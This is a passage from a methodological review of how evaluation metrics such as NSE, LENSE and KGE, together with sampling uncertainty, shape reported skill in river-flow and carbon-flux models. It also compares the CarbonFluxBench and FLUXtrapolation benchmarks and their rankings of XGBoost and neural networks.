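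Klotz and colleagues tested how often this matters by using one gauge's record to construct simulations with prescribed scores for low and high flows. The pooled score was often higher than both, by the most when each part scored 0.5 and 90% of the days counted as low flow. In a dry basin from CAMELS, an LSTM had an overall NSE above 0.7 but scored below 0 in four years, and below −0.5 in two of those. The flow varied so little in those four years that even the yearly mean was hard to beat, so a reader could mistake the low yearly scores for a breakdown of the model.

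To separate changes in the model's errors from changes in the river, the team wrote a variant of NSE with a fixed denominator, the "low-effort NSE" or LENSE:

$$\text{LENSE} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\frac{1}{T_R}\sum_{t=1}^{T_R}(y_t-\bar{y}_R)^2}$$

The numerator is the mean squared error over the *T* days tested. The denominator is the variance over a reference period *R* of $T_R$ days, normally the training period, and it stays the same whichever days the researcher tests. LENSE is therefore the mean squared error on a more familiar scale, and the score for a whole test set always lies between the scores for its parts. If all six observations in the small case serve as the reference, LENSE is 0.99 for each part and for the whole.

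In the dry basin, the yearly LENSE values varied less than the NSE values. They also made it possible to see a problem that was not visible in the NSE values. The year with the worst LENSE, −0.5, had an NSE above 0, presumably because large errors coincided with highly variable flow. Klotz and colleagues don't recommend LENSE as a replacement for NSE. Neither score is more correct, because NSE measures the errors relative to how much the river's flow varied that year, while LENSE measures how large they were.

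In cross-validation by region, researchers can report the average of the regional scores or one score for all the held-out predictions together. The two can differ widely, and readers can't tell from a sentence such as "we used five-fold cross-validation" which one was reported. The difference is small when researchers split data at random, because the parts then have similar means. It is largest for the splits that environmental scientists care about, such as wet and dry seasons, low and high flows, or different regions.

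### Pooled scores and per-site scores

The parts can also be sites. Suppose the two halves of the small case are two flux towers, and a model always predicts 2 at the first tower and 12 at the second. It has learned each site's average but nothing about day-to-day changes. Its NSE is 0 at each tower, but its pooled score is 1 − 4/154 = 0.97. A paper that reports a median NSE of 0.75 over individual towers may therefore have a better model than one that reports a pooled NSE of 0.97 over all towers.

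Pooling can also reverse the ranking of two models when both are tested at the same sites. In the next example, the squared spread is 2 at a site with little variation, 200 at a more variable site and 400 for the pooled data.

| | Quiet site | Variable site | Average of the two | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E, squared error | 0.2 | 60 | | 60.2 |
| Model E, NSE | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
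| Model F, squared error | 1.2 | 40 | | 41.2 |
| Model F, NSE | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Model E performs better if each site counts equally, but Model F performs better in the pooled comparison because the quiet site contributes almost nothing to the total error.

The appropriate score depends on the use. Mapping where forests take up most carbon requires a model that gets the differences between places right, and a pooled score rewards that. A reservoir manager needs to know how one river will change from day today, so the scores of individual rivers are more relevant. Per-site scores still have to be summarised. The median over sites, which river-flow papers favour, is unaffected by how badly a model does at its worst sites, whereas the mean can depend heavily on a few very poor scores. A 90th-percentile error describes the difficult sites directly.

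### The Kling–Gupta efficiency

Many hydrologists now use the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) instead of NSE or beside it. It combines three comparisons between predictions and observations:

$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (\alpha-1)^2 + (\beta-1)^2}$$

Here *r* is the correlation, α is again the ratio of the standard deviations, and β is the mean prediction divided by the mean observation. All three equal 1 for a perfect model, and KGE is 1 minus the Euclidean distance between (*r*, α, β) and (1, 1, 1).

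One motive for KGE was a weakness of NSE that the decomposition above makes visible. For a given correlation, NSE is highest when α equals *r*, so a model with imperfect correlation gains by varying less than the real river. Take two models that both have a correlation of 0.8 and the correct mean:

| | α | r² | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped model | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Full-range model | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

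The two models have the same squared correlation, but the damped model has the higher Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) and the full-range model has the higher Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE). The damped model has smaller errors on average, but it will tend to underestimate floods.

Readers who are used to NSE often misread KGE. If a model predicts the mean flow every day, β is 1 and α is 0. The correlation is strictly undefined, but Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, set it to 0, since the constant prediction has no relation to the changes in flow. Then

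$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(0-1)^2+(0-1)^2+(1-1)^2} = 1-\sqrt{2} \approx -0.41$$

Always predicting the observed mean gives a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0 but a Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) of about −0.41, so a model with a KGE of −0.2 can still be better than the mean. Knoben, Freer and Woods list published studies that treat negative KGE values as failures, including one of Knoben's own that hid such values in its figures.

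A rescaled version, the KGE skill score, divides the distance from a perfect score by √2, so that always predicting the observed mean scores 0. A KGE of 0.70 becomes 0.79, so a paper that switches to the skill score appears to improve by 0.09. Another variant replaces the standard deviations in α with coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If a model's predictions are all 20% too high but otherwise perfect, the original formula gives 0.72 and this variant gives 0.80. As with R², papers that report KGE need to state which formula they used.

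There is no general way to convert between Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) and Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) scores. Knoben, Freer and Woods added a constant to every value in the flow records from three CAMELS basins, which produced a "simulation" with perfect timing and variability but too high a mean.

| Coefficient of variation of the flow | Excess in the mean | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 39% | −0.95 | 0.61 |
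| 2.06 | 40% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5.00 | 97% | 0.96 | 0.03 |

When a model overestimates river flow by a constant amount, its Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) is 1 minus the excess as a fraction of mean flow. Its Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is 1 minus the square of that fraction divided by the coefficient of variation of the observed flow, with the division done before squaring. An excess of 40% therefore gives a KGE of 0.6 on any river, but it lowers NSE sharply on a steady river and very little on an erratic one.

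### How 17 simple rivals gained ground

Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty*, compared the US National Water Model, which forecasts flow for millions of river reaches, with 17 very simple predictions at about 4,900 gauges. One simple prediction used the average flow for each calendar day, and another smoothed and delayed the rainfall. The model beat the best simple prediction in about 70% of the basins used to calibrate it when scored by KGE, but in 79.3% when scored by NSE. In the other basins, the share was about half by KGE and 63.4% by NSE.

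The simulations were identical in both comparisons. Gründemann and colleagues were somewhat surprised by the result, especially since the model's developers had calibrated it on KGE. They tentatively suggest that in some basins the simple predictions had a more accurate mean but a much worse correlation, and errors in correlation weigh more heavily in NSE than in KGE. They also picked the best of the 17 simple predictions for each basin after seeing the evaluation scores, which gives the simple predictions a slight advantage under either metric.

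### Experts disagree about KGE

Gupta, one of the two hydrologists KGE is named after, co-wrote one of the newest criticisms of the metric, *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (Jawad, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The main objection is that NSE and the KGE skill score both compare a model with the long-term mean, as if a river's behaviour stayed the same through seasons, droughts and changes in land use. The paper adds that models trained on KGE still reproduce high flows better than low ones. Its proposed replacement compares the model with a reference that changes over time. Jawad and colleagues report that models trained with this replacement reproduced the flow better in wet and dry years and at all flow levels.

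The choice of reference matters just as much for NSE. Suppose the average flow for each calendar day explains 60% of the variance in a snow-fed river's flow, and a model has an NSE of 0.70. The model removes only a quarter of the error left by the calendar average, since 1 − 0.30/0.40 = 0.25. An NSE of 0.70 would be a much greater achievement on a river whose flow has no seasonal pattern.

Koutsoyiannis objects to KGE on other grounds. He considers it an arbitrary combination of three useful indicators, less sensitive than NSE, and unusable when the observed mean is zero, because β divides by that mean. The last objection is especially relevant to carbon fluxes. At a forest where uptake and respiration nearly balance, observed NEE might have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 3, while the predicted mean is 0.3. The difference of 0.2 lowers NSE by less than 0.005, but β is 3, so KGE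 can't be higher than −1. The β term also depends on where a scale puts its zero, so converting temperatures from degrees Celsius to kelvins changes a forecast's KGE but not its NSE.

Khatami, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined how NSE, the KGE skill score and a metric based on absolute errors respond to different kinds of error, then used all three to evaluate two river models on Australian catchments. They judged the KGE skill score the most reliable. They also found that changing only the metric could change which model runs counted as acceptable, and therefore the inferred source of the river's water, such as groundwater or rain running off saturated soil. The two conclusions can be reconciled because KGE is useful for flow, which has a clearly positive mean and whose variability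 matters to users, but is a poor choice for a quantity that can average out to zero.

### A few days can decide the score

Even with an agreed formula, a score depends on which days are in the test set. *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling* (Clark, Vogel and colleagues, 2021) examined this sampling uncertainty in many catchments and found it substantial for both NSE and KGE. Squared errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few far larger than the rest, so a handful of data points can strongly influence the score.

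*How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes* (Knoben, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that a few time steps can account for much of a model's total error. In one basin, 10 of about 4,000 time steps accounted for some 70% of the total error. In many of the 671 CAMELS basins, fewer than 20 days out of 15 years accounted for half of the total error.

Suppose a model has an NSE of 0.75, and ten flood days contribute 70% of its squared error and 40% of the spread of the observations. Its score would change with the number of such days in the test period, even if the model were equally good throughout. If those floods had fallen just outside the test period, the error would shrink to 30% of its former value and the spread to 60%, giving a score of about 1 − 0.25 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.88. If the test period had contained twice as many such days, the score would be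 about 1 − 0.25 × 1.7/1.4 = 0.70.

Clark and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in a score by resampling. Their software splits the record into years and draws years at random, allowing repeats, until it has a new record of the original length. It computes the score, repeats the process 1,000 times and reports the range of scores. In most of the 671 basins, the uncertainty interval was wider than 0.10 for both NSE and KGE, and many published improvements are much smaller than that.

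Knoben, Raman and colleagues used the method to reconsider a comparison of 36 traditional river models in 559 basins. By KGE alone, almost every model was the best in at least one basin. They counted a model as equivalent to the best if its score lay within the best model's interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A set of four models included one equivalent to the best in 95% of the basins, and a set of ten did so in all of them. The weakest model was equivalent to the best in at least 50 basins, and all 36 models were equivalent to the best in seven basins.

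The same problem can undermine a statistically significant result. *Large sample assessment of varying spatial resolution* compares versions of one model with grid cells of 3 km, 1 km and 200 m in 454 CAMELS basins. The difference in KGE scores between the coarsest and finest versions was significant, but the study called this result inconclusive after assessing the sampling uncertainty.

### When a gain of 0.01 is real

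A gain below 0.10 can still be real, however. When two models predict the same days, a flood that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the uncertainty cancels in the difference between their scores. Checking whether their intervals overlap ignores this. An interval of 0.10 from the 5th to the 95th percentile corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 across the resampled records, the standard deviation of their difference is only 0.013, compared with 0.042 if the scores come from unrelated test periods.

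Averaging over many basins reduces the uncertainty further, though by less than it would if the basins were independent, since one wet year can affect a whole region. Suppose a study averages over 500 basins and the chance differences correlate at 0.1 between basins. The standard error of the average difference is then about 0.004 for models tested on the same days and 0.014 for models tested in unrelated periods. A gain of 0.01 is more than twice the standard error in the first case but less than one standard error in the second.

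The correlations in this calculation are guesses, but researchers can avoid guessing by resampling the years and computing both models' scores on each resampled record. Yang and colleagues reported a lead of 0.011 for h-Diffusion across 516 basins. The models were tested on the same period, so the lead may well be more than noise, although their inputs differed. In a single basin, a lead of that size would mean very little.

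Large differences in score are less likely to result from sampling uncertainty. In the National Water Model comparison, the intervals for the model and the best simple prediction did not overlap in nearly three quarters of the basins outside the calibration set. Gründemann and colleagues concluded that sampling uncertainty was a minor concern for most of their results.

### Several metrics, or one chosen in advance

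Klotz and colleagues recommend evaluating models with a range of metrics, preferably ones that suit the application, and Koutsoyiannis also favours multiple criteria. The examples above support this advice. In the erratic basin, anyone who saw both the NSE of 0.96 and the KGE of 0.03 would investigate and find that the mean was almost twice as high as it should have been. Knoben, Raman and colleagues repeated their analysis with models calibrated on the inverse of the flow, which emphasizes dry periods. The smallest set of models that covered all the basins only partly overlapped with the original set, so a ranking based on one kind of score may not help a user with a different purpose.

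Researchers can compute many metrics and then emphasize the one that most favours their model. Suppose two models are equally good, so that each metric favours the new one with a probability of one half. With five unrelated metrics, the chance that at least one favours it is 97%. Real metrics overlap, but if the differences in score between the models follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the chance is still 83%. Adjustable metrics give researchers even more choice. When Knoben, Freer and Woods gave the variability term five times the weight of the other two, to suit a study of flood peaks, the KGE rose from 0.03 to 0.81. That weighting is reasonable for such a study if the researchers choose it before they see the scores.

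Additional metrics can also give false reassurance. One common measure is the percentage bias in the highest 2% of flows. If two floods were both 100, and a model predicts 150 for one and 50 for the other, the bias is zero although both predictions are badly wrong. The measure also doesn't account for dates, so a flood that the model simulates in the wrong month can offset one it missed.

Some hydrologists prefer trusting the established metrics to adding more. In *In Defense of Metrics* (2023), Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues compared metrics with expert judgement and concluded that they "sufficiently encode typical human preferences" about the performance of hydrological models. This is a good answer to the complaint that a single number misses everything an experienced hydrologist would see in a graph of the flow, but it doesn't settle whether a gain of 0.01 matters or whether experts'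 general preferences match a particular user's needs. Klotz and Gauch worked on both this defence and the warning about parts and wholes. The two are compatible because a metric can agree with experts on one river and still mislead readers who compare scores across rivers or periods.

Gründemann and colleagues note that the metrics NSE and KGE have been used for so long that they serve as an informal shared test environment. A study that reports only a new metric, however well designed, can't be compared with earlier work unless someone recomputes the scores.

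The best compromise is to name one main metric before testing, justify it by the intended use, and report the same secondary metrics for every model, including metrics on which the new model does worse. Publishing the predictions would let readers compute any other score. The choice of main metric should also take account of how the models were trained. Training on squared error tends to produce the damped behaviour in the earlier example, while calibration on KGE pushes a model towards the full range, so a comparison by either metric can favour the model trained on it. Researchers can train both models on the same objective where possible, or report *r*, α and β separately so that readers can see where the difference arises.

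## Two carbon-flux benchmarks that cannot be compared

Rozanov, Renganathan and colleagues (2026), in *CarbonFluxBench*, are among the carbon-flux modelers who complain that differences between studies make reported gains hard to interpret.

Their examples include three efforts to map fluxes worldwide. FLUXCOM combined several families of algorithms and came in two versions, one using only satellite data and one that also used weather data. X-BASE, the first product of its successor FLUXCOM-X, uses XGBoost. MetaFlux uses neural networks that first train on regions with many towers and then adapt to regions with few, such as the tropics.

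| Product | Inputs | Time step | Width of a grid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXCOM, satellite version | satellite data | 8 days | 0.083° |
| FLUXCOM, weather version | satellite data, daily weather | daily | 0.5° |
| FLUXCOM-X (X-BASE) | satellite data, weather | hourly | 0.05° |
| MetaFlux | satellite data, weather | daily and monthly | 0.25° |

A grid cell in the FLUXCOM weather version covers a hundred times the area of one in X-BASE. The table also leaves out several choices. X-BASE uses data from 294 towers, according to *WOMBAT v2.S* (2025), and takes GPP from the night-time method. *Global Estimates of L-band Vegetation Optical Depth and Soil Permittivity* (2023) lists WFDEI and GSWP3 among the weather products used in the FLUXCOM weather version. The errors reported for X-BASE and the FLUXCOM weather version are therefore not comparable.

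*CarbonSense*, released in 2025, gathered data from 385 locations because the field had no standard dataset, but it came without fixed splits or a scoring protocol. In 2026, two teams released benchmarks that had both.

### What each team wanted to test

Rozanov and colleagues designed CarbonFluxBench, first released as CarbonBench, to bring machine-learning researchers into upscaling. Most existing tests of how well models transfer to new conditions involve classification, and most time-series benchmarks test predictions of future values at known places. CarbonFluxBench tests predictions of daily GPP, RECO and NEE at towers outside the training set. It includes the 474 towers with complete inputs and targets. The records start in 2000, when the NASA satellite instrument MODIS became operational.

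Users can choose 6, 36 or 150 weather variables from ERA5-Land. The team used six for its main results to limit the computation needed for training and give later users a consistent starting point. One split holds out about a fifth of the towers of each vegetation type, or half if the type is rare, and the other holds out a fifth of the towers in each climate class. The team scores every test tower separately and reports the median and quartiles, so that good results in well-observed ecosystems don't obscure failures elsewhere. Alongside R² and RMSE, it reports the mean absolute error divided by the tower's mean flux, to compare towers with large and small fluxes.

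These splits test models on new towers, but every vegetation type and climate class appears in both the training and test sets. The abstract nevertheless describes the splits as tests on unseen vegetation types and climates.

Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026), three of whom had helped build FLUXCOM or X-BASE, instead wanted the results of *FLUXtrapolation* to carry over to such products. They therefore followed FLUXCOM-X in its hourly time step, choice of inputs and quality checks. For satellite data they used VIIRS, which is newer than MODIS and has records starting in 2015. This left 207 towers and the years 2015–2022.

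Fries and colleagues intended their three splits to be progressively harder. In the first, models train on data up to 2018 and are tested on later years at the same towers. The second holds out 40 random towers, and the third holds out the 40 warmest. They report the 90th percentile of the towers' errors as well as the median, because a good median can hide severe failures at some towers. They also score weekly, seasonal and yearly values, which many users of flux maps need.

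| | CarbonFluxBench | FLUXtrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Towers and years | 474, 2000–2024 | 207, 2015–2022 |
| Time step | daily | hourly, with scores at longer scales too |
| Weather inputs | ERA5-Land, 6, 36 or 150 variables | temperature, dryness and sunlight measured at the tower, plus four calculated sunlight variables |
| Satellite inputs | MODIS reflectance in seven bands, cloud cover, viewing angles | three VIIRS vegetation and water indices, day and night surface temperature |
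| Site description | vegetation type, climate class | vegetation type |
| Targets | GPP, RECO, NEE, predicted together | GPP, NEE, evapotranspiration, predicted separately |
| Splits | new towers, balanced by vegetation or by climate | later years; random new towers; warmest towers |
| Test data | best-quality days | hours that pass the quality checks |
| Main scores | median and quartiles of R², RMSE and normalised error | median and 90th percentile of RMSE |

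Both benchmarks have GPP and NEE as targets, but their errors cannot be compared directly, even though their units are almost the same size. One micromole of carbon dioxide per square metre per second, the unit in FLUXtrapolation, equals 1.04 grams of carbon per square metre per day, the unit in CarbonFluxBench. XGBoost's median RMSE for GPP was 1.83 on the vegetation split in the first release of CarbonFluxBench, but 3.5 on the random towers of FLUXtrapolation. Much of the difference probably comes from the time step, because the RMSE fell to 1.9 when Fries and colleagues averaged the FLUXtrapolation predictions over weeks.

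### Is XGBoost a strong method?

The answer matters because X-BASE relies on XGBoost. XGBoost looks weak in CarbonFluxBench, where its median R² for RECO on the vegetation split is 0.060, against 0.350 for LightGBM, another program that builds boosted decision trees. Fries and colleagues, however, list XGBoost among their three best methods for evapotranspiration.

Their overall skill score is the average fraction by which a model's RMSE improves on that of linear regression, across all splits and time scales. XGBoost does well on it for every flux:

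| Flux | XGBoost, median | Best model, median | XGBoost, 90th percentile | Best model, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evapotranspiration | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GPP | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| NEE | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

It ranks fourth for GPP and NEE by median score, but is never more than 0.03 behind the best model and comes first for NEE at the 90th percentile.

Any of these differences could help to explain why XGBoost trails in one benchmark and not in the other:

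1. **Competing models.** CarbonFluxBench includes seven neural networks that receive 30 days of inputs, while XGBoost receives one day. In FLUXtrapolation every model receives a single hour, and two of XGBoost's six rivals are linear regression and a constant prediction.
2. **Model settings.** The teams tuned XGBoost in different ways.
3. **Target.** FLUXtrapolation doesn't include RECO, and CarbonFluxBench doesn't include evapotranspiration.
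4. **Time step.** Hourly fluxes follow the sun, which any competent model can learn, so models may look more alike than they do on daily data.
5. **Weather inputs.** Measurements from the tower describe local conditions better than ERA5-Land does, but CarbonFluxBench also supplies rainfall and leaf area.
6. **Satellite inputs.** A vegetation index combines several bands into one number. A decision tree that receives the separate bands needs many splits to approximate the same combination.
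7. **Towers and years.** CarbonFluxBench has more than twice as many towers and a much longer period, and neural networks may gain more from the extra data.
8. **Split.** Only FLUXtrapolation tests later years at known towers, or holds out the warmest towers as a group.
9. **Training procedure.** Rozanov and colleagues train on data of all qualities, with more weight on good days and rare ecosystems, and predict all three fluxes together. Fries and colleagues train only on data that pass their checks, one flux at a time.
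10. **Metric.** A modest difference in RMSE can become a large difference in R² at towers where the flux varies little.

LightGBM and XGBoost were compared using the same towers, inputs, target, split and metric, and both used only one day of data at a time. The two programs work in much the same way, so the gap of 0.29 between their scores probably comes largely from their settings.

The settings in the benchmark's first release suggest two possible causes. They specify 1,000 trees for LightGBM but no number for XGBoost. They also limit both programs to trees ten levels deep, which allows XGBoost up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end points per tree, whereas LightGBM stops at 31 unless the user changes the default. Larger trees can memorize more about the training towers. Fries and colleagues instead tried ten random combinations of settings, with depths of 3 to 10 levels and 100 to 1,000 trees. For the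 new-tower splits, they chose the combination that performed best on held-out training towers.

Poor settings may not be the whole explanation. *Task Aware Modulation using Representation Learning for Upsaling of Terrestrial Carbon Fluxes* (Rozanov, Renganathan and Kumar, 2026) gave XGBoost the settings of X-BASE and tested it on 164 towers outside the X-BASE site list. XGBoost's average RMSE for daily GPP was 2.17, close to X-BASE's 2.18, so the paper seems to have reproduced the older method fairly well. An LSTM that also received the site's vegetation type and similar fixed properties (CT-LSTM) had an RMSE of 2.03. TAM-RL, which uses one network to summarize a site's characteristics and adjust a second network to suit them, reached 1.97.

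XGBoost's errors were thus 7% to 10% larger than those of networks given 45 days of inputs. This disadvantage is real but much smaller than a drop from 0.350 to 0.060 suggests. The team's summary also makes the gap sound larger than it is by reporting a 43.8% increase in R² for NEE from X-BASE to TAM-RL, which is a rise from 0.16 to 0.23.

### Rankings that move inside CarbonFluxBench

XGBoost's rank also varies between columns of the same results table. The first release of CarbonFluxBench, with 567 towers, reported these R² scores for RECO. The lower quartile is the score that a quarter of the test towers fell below.

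| Model | Vegetation split, median | Vegetation split, lower quartile | Climate split, median | Climate split, lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.330 | −0.093 | 0.216 | −0.601 |
| LightGBM | 0.464 | −0.215 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| CT-LSTM | 0.406 | −0.317 | 0.467 | 0.062 |
| Transformer | 0.376 | −0.498 | 0.464 | −0.089 |
| TAM-RL | 0.459 | −0.411 | 0.480 | 0.085 |

On the vegetation split, XGBoost came seventh of nine models by the median but first by the lower quartile. On the climate split, it came last by both. LightGBM, a tree-based model, had the highest median on both splits, although the team wrote that networks with 30 days of inputs beat the tree-based models for every flux. The team also wrote that TAM-RL did consistently better at difficult towers. This holds for GPP, but for RECO on the vegetation split TAM-RL came only sixth by the lower quartile.

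For GPP, TAM-RL had the highest median on the vegetation split, at 0.631. The Transformer, a network that can relate any day in its window to any other, had the highest median on the climate split, at 0.709, but ranked fifth there by lower quartile. Rozanov and colleagues concluded that the climate split causes worse failures at difficult towers. Their GPP results for the Transformer show the opposite pattern, with a lower quartile of 0.311 on the climate split and 0.198 on the vegetation split. The conclusion fits better for NEE, where CT-LSTM's lower quartile was −0.145 on the climate split and 0.004 on the vegetation split.

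Some of these differences may be due to chance. Both splits hold out new towers from familiar classes, so they are largely two draws from the same pool. The Transformer's median GPP score rose by 0.109 from the vegetation split to the climate split. Judging by the spread of its scores, the standard error of that difference is about 0.07, so the rise is less than two standard errors. Ten or more draws of each kind would show whether balancing by climate changes the test.

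The benchmark itself also changed between the first release and the conference version, with the number of towers falling from 567 to 474. On the vegetation split, XGBoost's median R² for RECO dropped from 0.330 to 0.060 and LightGBM's from 0.464 to 0.350, while CT-LSTM's rose from 0.406 to 0.451. LightGBM went from 0.058 ahead of CT-LSTM to 0.101 behind it. The change of towers may be the main reason, but a new draw of test towers or new settings could have contributed.

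Anyone who cites a CarbonFluxBench score should therefore name the version. A mirrored copy of the dataset card lists 573 towers, which matches neither paper. The first release lists totals of 115 and 119 towers for the test sets of its two splits, but its counts by class add up to 119 and 114.

The number of weather inputs also affects the scores. In the conference version, going from 6 to 36 to 150 variables lowered CT-LSTM's median R² for GPP on the climate split from 0.648 to 0.625 and then 0.584. For NEE, the plain LSTM improved from 0.241 to 0.315 with 36 variables. Rozanov and colleagues suggest that soil moisture and soil temperature help a model separate uptake from respiration, which matters most for NEE. The extra inputs seem to reduce accuracy at difficult towers. CT-LSTM's lower quartile for GPP on the vegetation split fell from 0.179 with 6 variables to 0.099 with 36. The team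 thinks the networks use the additional variables to learn peculiarities of the training towers.

### Which FLUXtrapolation split is hardest?

For evapotranspiration, the best baseline's median hourly RMSE rises from 0.039 mm per hour for later years to 0.047 for random towers and 0.056 for the warmest towers. The best model varies across these three splits. XGBoost scores 0.040, 0.047 and 0.056, so it ties for first on random towers and ranks first on the warmest towers.

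The order is different for GPP, where the lowest median errors on the three splits are 2.3, 3.2 and 3.0. By this measure, the warmest towers are slightly easier than random ones. But a constant prediction also does better on the warmest towers, with errors of 6.2, 6.9 and 5.4 on the three splits. Dividing the best model's error by that of the constant prediction gives 0.37, 0.46 and 0.56, which is the intended order. The warm towers have smaller errors partly because their GPP is easier to approximate with one number.

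Fries and colleagues also examined why the splits are hard. They gave more weight to test data whose inputs resembled the training data, then measured how much a tree model's error still rose. For evapotranspiration, it rose by 14% in later years, 8% at random towers and 21% at the warmest towers. For GPP, the increases on the same splits were 14%, 17% and 2%. The order is reversed between the two fluxes, so no single ranking from easy to hard can apply to every flux. The increases suggest that the same weather and vegetation produced different fluxes in the test data than in the training data, perhaps because of soil properties that the inputs don't include.

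The model with the lowest 90th-percentile error can depend on the time scale. On the warmest towers, XGBoost had the lowest hourly error for evapotranspiration, at 8.4, against 9.0 for both a plain neural network and CORAL, a network trained to represent different sites in a similar way. For weekly averages, CORAL had the lowest error, at 3.9, followed by the plain network at 4.0 and XGBoost at 4.4. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the groups with the largest errors, had a weekly error of 7.3, worse than a constant prediction. With 40 test towers, the 90th percentile depends on the few towers with the largest errors, so the smaller gaps could easily change with a different set of towers.

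### An experiment that could settle the XGBoost question

An easy first step would be to tune XGBoost on CarbonFluxBench with the hyperparameter search that Fries and colleagues used, changing nothing else. If its median R² for RECO rose from 0.060 to about 0.35, settings would explain most of its deficit against LightGBM, though they might not explain why both models trail CT-LSTM.

A crossed experiment could separate the remaining causes. It would use towers that appear in both benchmarks, of which there are many, and the shared years 2015–2022. FLUXtrapolation has no RECO target, but RECO = NEE + GPP, so researchers could reconstruct it if both fluxes come from the same version of the tower record. They would then vary four choices:

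| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | CarbonFluxBench procedure | FLUXtrapolation procedure |
| Inputs | ERA5-Land and MODIS bands | tower weather and VIIRS indices |
| Time step | daily | hourly |
| Test towers | random | warmest |

This gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations, each of which would include XGBoost, LightGBM, a plain neural network given one time step, and CT-LSTM given 30 days of inputs. The plain network is needed because CT-LSTM differs from XGBoost both in being a neural network and in having a memory. Memory would be the likely reason if CT-LSTM beat the other three models, but it could not be the main reason if both networks beat both tree models.

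With ten draws of random towers and one set of the warmest towers, the experiment needs 8 × 10 + 8 = 88 rounds, or 352 trained models for each flux, plus tuning. Fries and colleagues trained their neural networks in one or two hours each on one graphics card. An hourly CT-LSTM would take longer, but a university group could run the whole experiment. Comparing the two benchmarks' metrics needs no extra runs.

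For each configuration *c*, they could measure XGBoost's relative deficit against a given rival:

$$g(c) = \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{XGBoost}}(c)}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{rival}}(c)} - 1$$

In the published results for GPP, the deficit is 16% against CT-LSTM on the vegetation split of the first CarbonFluxBench release, and 0% against the plain network on the random towers of FLUXtrapolation. To find the effect of the inputs, for example, researchers would average the change in *g* over the eight pairs of configurations that differ only in their inputs. If the change varied widely between pairs, the effect of the inputs would depend on the other choices, and changing one choice at a time could give a misleading answer. A final run with all 474 towers and all years would show whether neural networks gain more than XGBoost from additional data.

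### The comparison with MiCASA

Rozanov and colleagues also compared their baselines with MiCASA, a process model that calculates carbon fluxes from equations for plant growth and decay. They report that MiCASA performed worse than every baseline. But MiCASA predicts related but different quantities. Its measure of plant uptake is net primary production, which is GPP minus the carbon that plants respire. Its respiration term covers only microbes and other organisms that consume dead material, so it equals RECO minus the same plant respiration.

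Suppose plants respire half of what they take up, and GPP at a tower has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. A process model that predicts net primary production perfectly is then wrong about GPP by half its value every day. The mean squared error is ¼ × (6² + 4²) = 13, and

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{13}{16} \approx 0.19$$

The low score would not reflect the model's quality. A fair test needs either an estimate of plant respiration to add to both outputs or tower data with that respiration removed, and either would introduce its own errors.

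NEE avoids this problem because plant respiration cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. MiCASA also does better on NEE than the team's summary suggests. On the climate split, its R² for NEE is 0.133, compared with 0.107 for Patch-Transformer, a Transformer that reads the days in blocks. Most of the trained models still beat MiCASA on NEE, but their training data were tower records processed in the same way as the test data, while MiCASA predicts averages over whole grid cells. Rozanov and colleagues suggest that a neural network could train first on the output of process models, because these cover the whole land surface, and then on the tower records.

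## What happens to reported gains when models are re-run under the same conditions

When somebody re-runs a new model beside its rivals, its reported lead can shrink or vanish for reasons that have little to do with the model. The study configurations may have differed, the authors may have tuned the older model (the baseline) less carefully than their own, or the new model may have had a lucky training run. Roughly,

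$$\text{reported gain} = \text{model} + \text{configuration} + \text{tuning} + \text{chance}$$

Matching the two models' configurations and tuning both equally hard removes score differences caused by setup and tuning, and averaging over many training runs evens out chance variation. Few studies do all of this, so when a re-run changes a ranking, it is often unclear why.

### River models calibrated by their own experts

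Traditional river models have parameters, such as how fast the soil drains, which modelers adjust until the simulated flow matches a gauge record. This calibration takes skill, and a group that sets up a competitor's model may unintentionally do it badly. *CAMELS benchmark models* (Kratzert, 2019) avoids this problem by using finished simulations from groups that had calibrated the models themselves. It covers five models (SAC-SMA, VIC, HBV, FUSE and mHM) in ten versions. All the groups used the Maurer weather data, calibrated on October 1999 to September 2008, and tested on the ten years before that.

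The files contain simulated and observed daily flow for the test years, so anyone can compute any metric on any subset of basins without rerunning the old models. They include two versions of HBV, one averaging 1,000 uncalibrated runs and the other averaging 100 calibrated runs. The difference between the two shows how much calibration improves the results. Beating only the uncalibrated version is weak evidence of a new model's skill.

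The collection lacks runs of some models for some basins, so one later study could use only 447 basins. Its FUSE runs came from unfinished development work and might not reflect the model's final performance. Still, the collection removes the two most obvious objections to a claim that an LSTM beats traditional models, namely different weather data and badly calibrated traditional models. The LSTM also kept its lead over SAC-SMA when Kratzert and colleagues later recalibrated SAC-SMA on each weather product.

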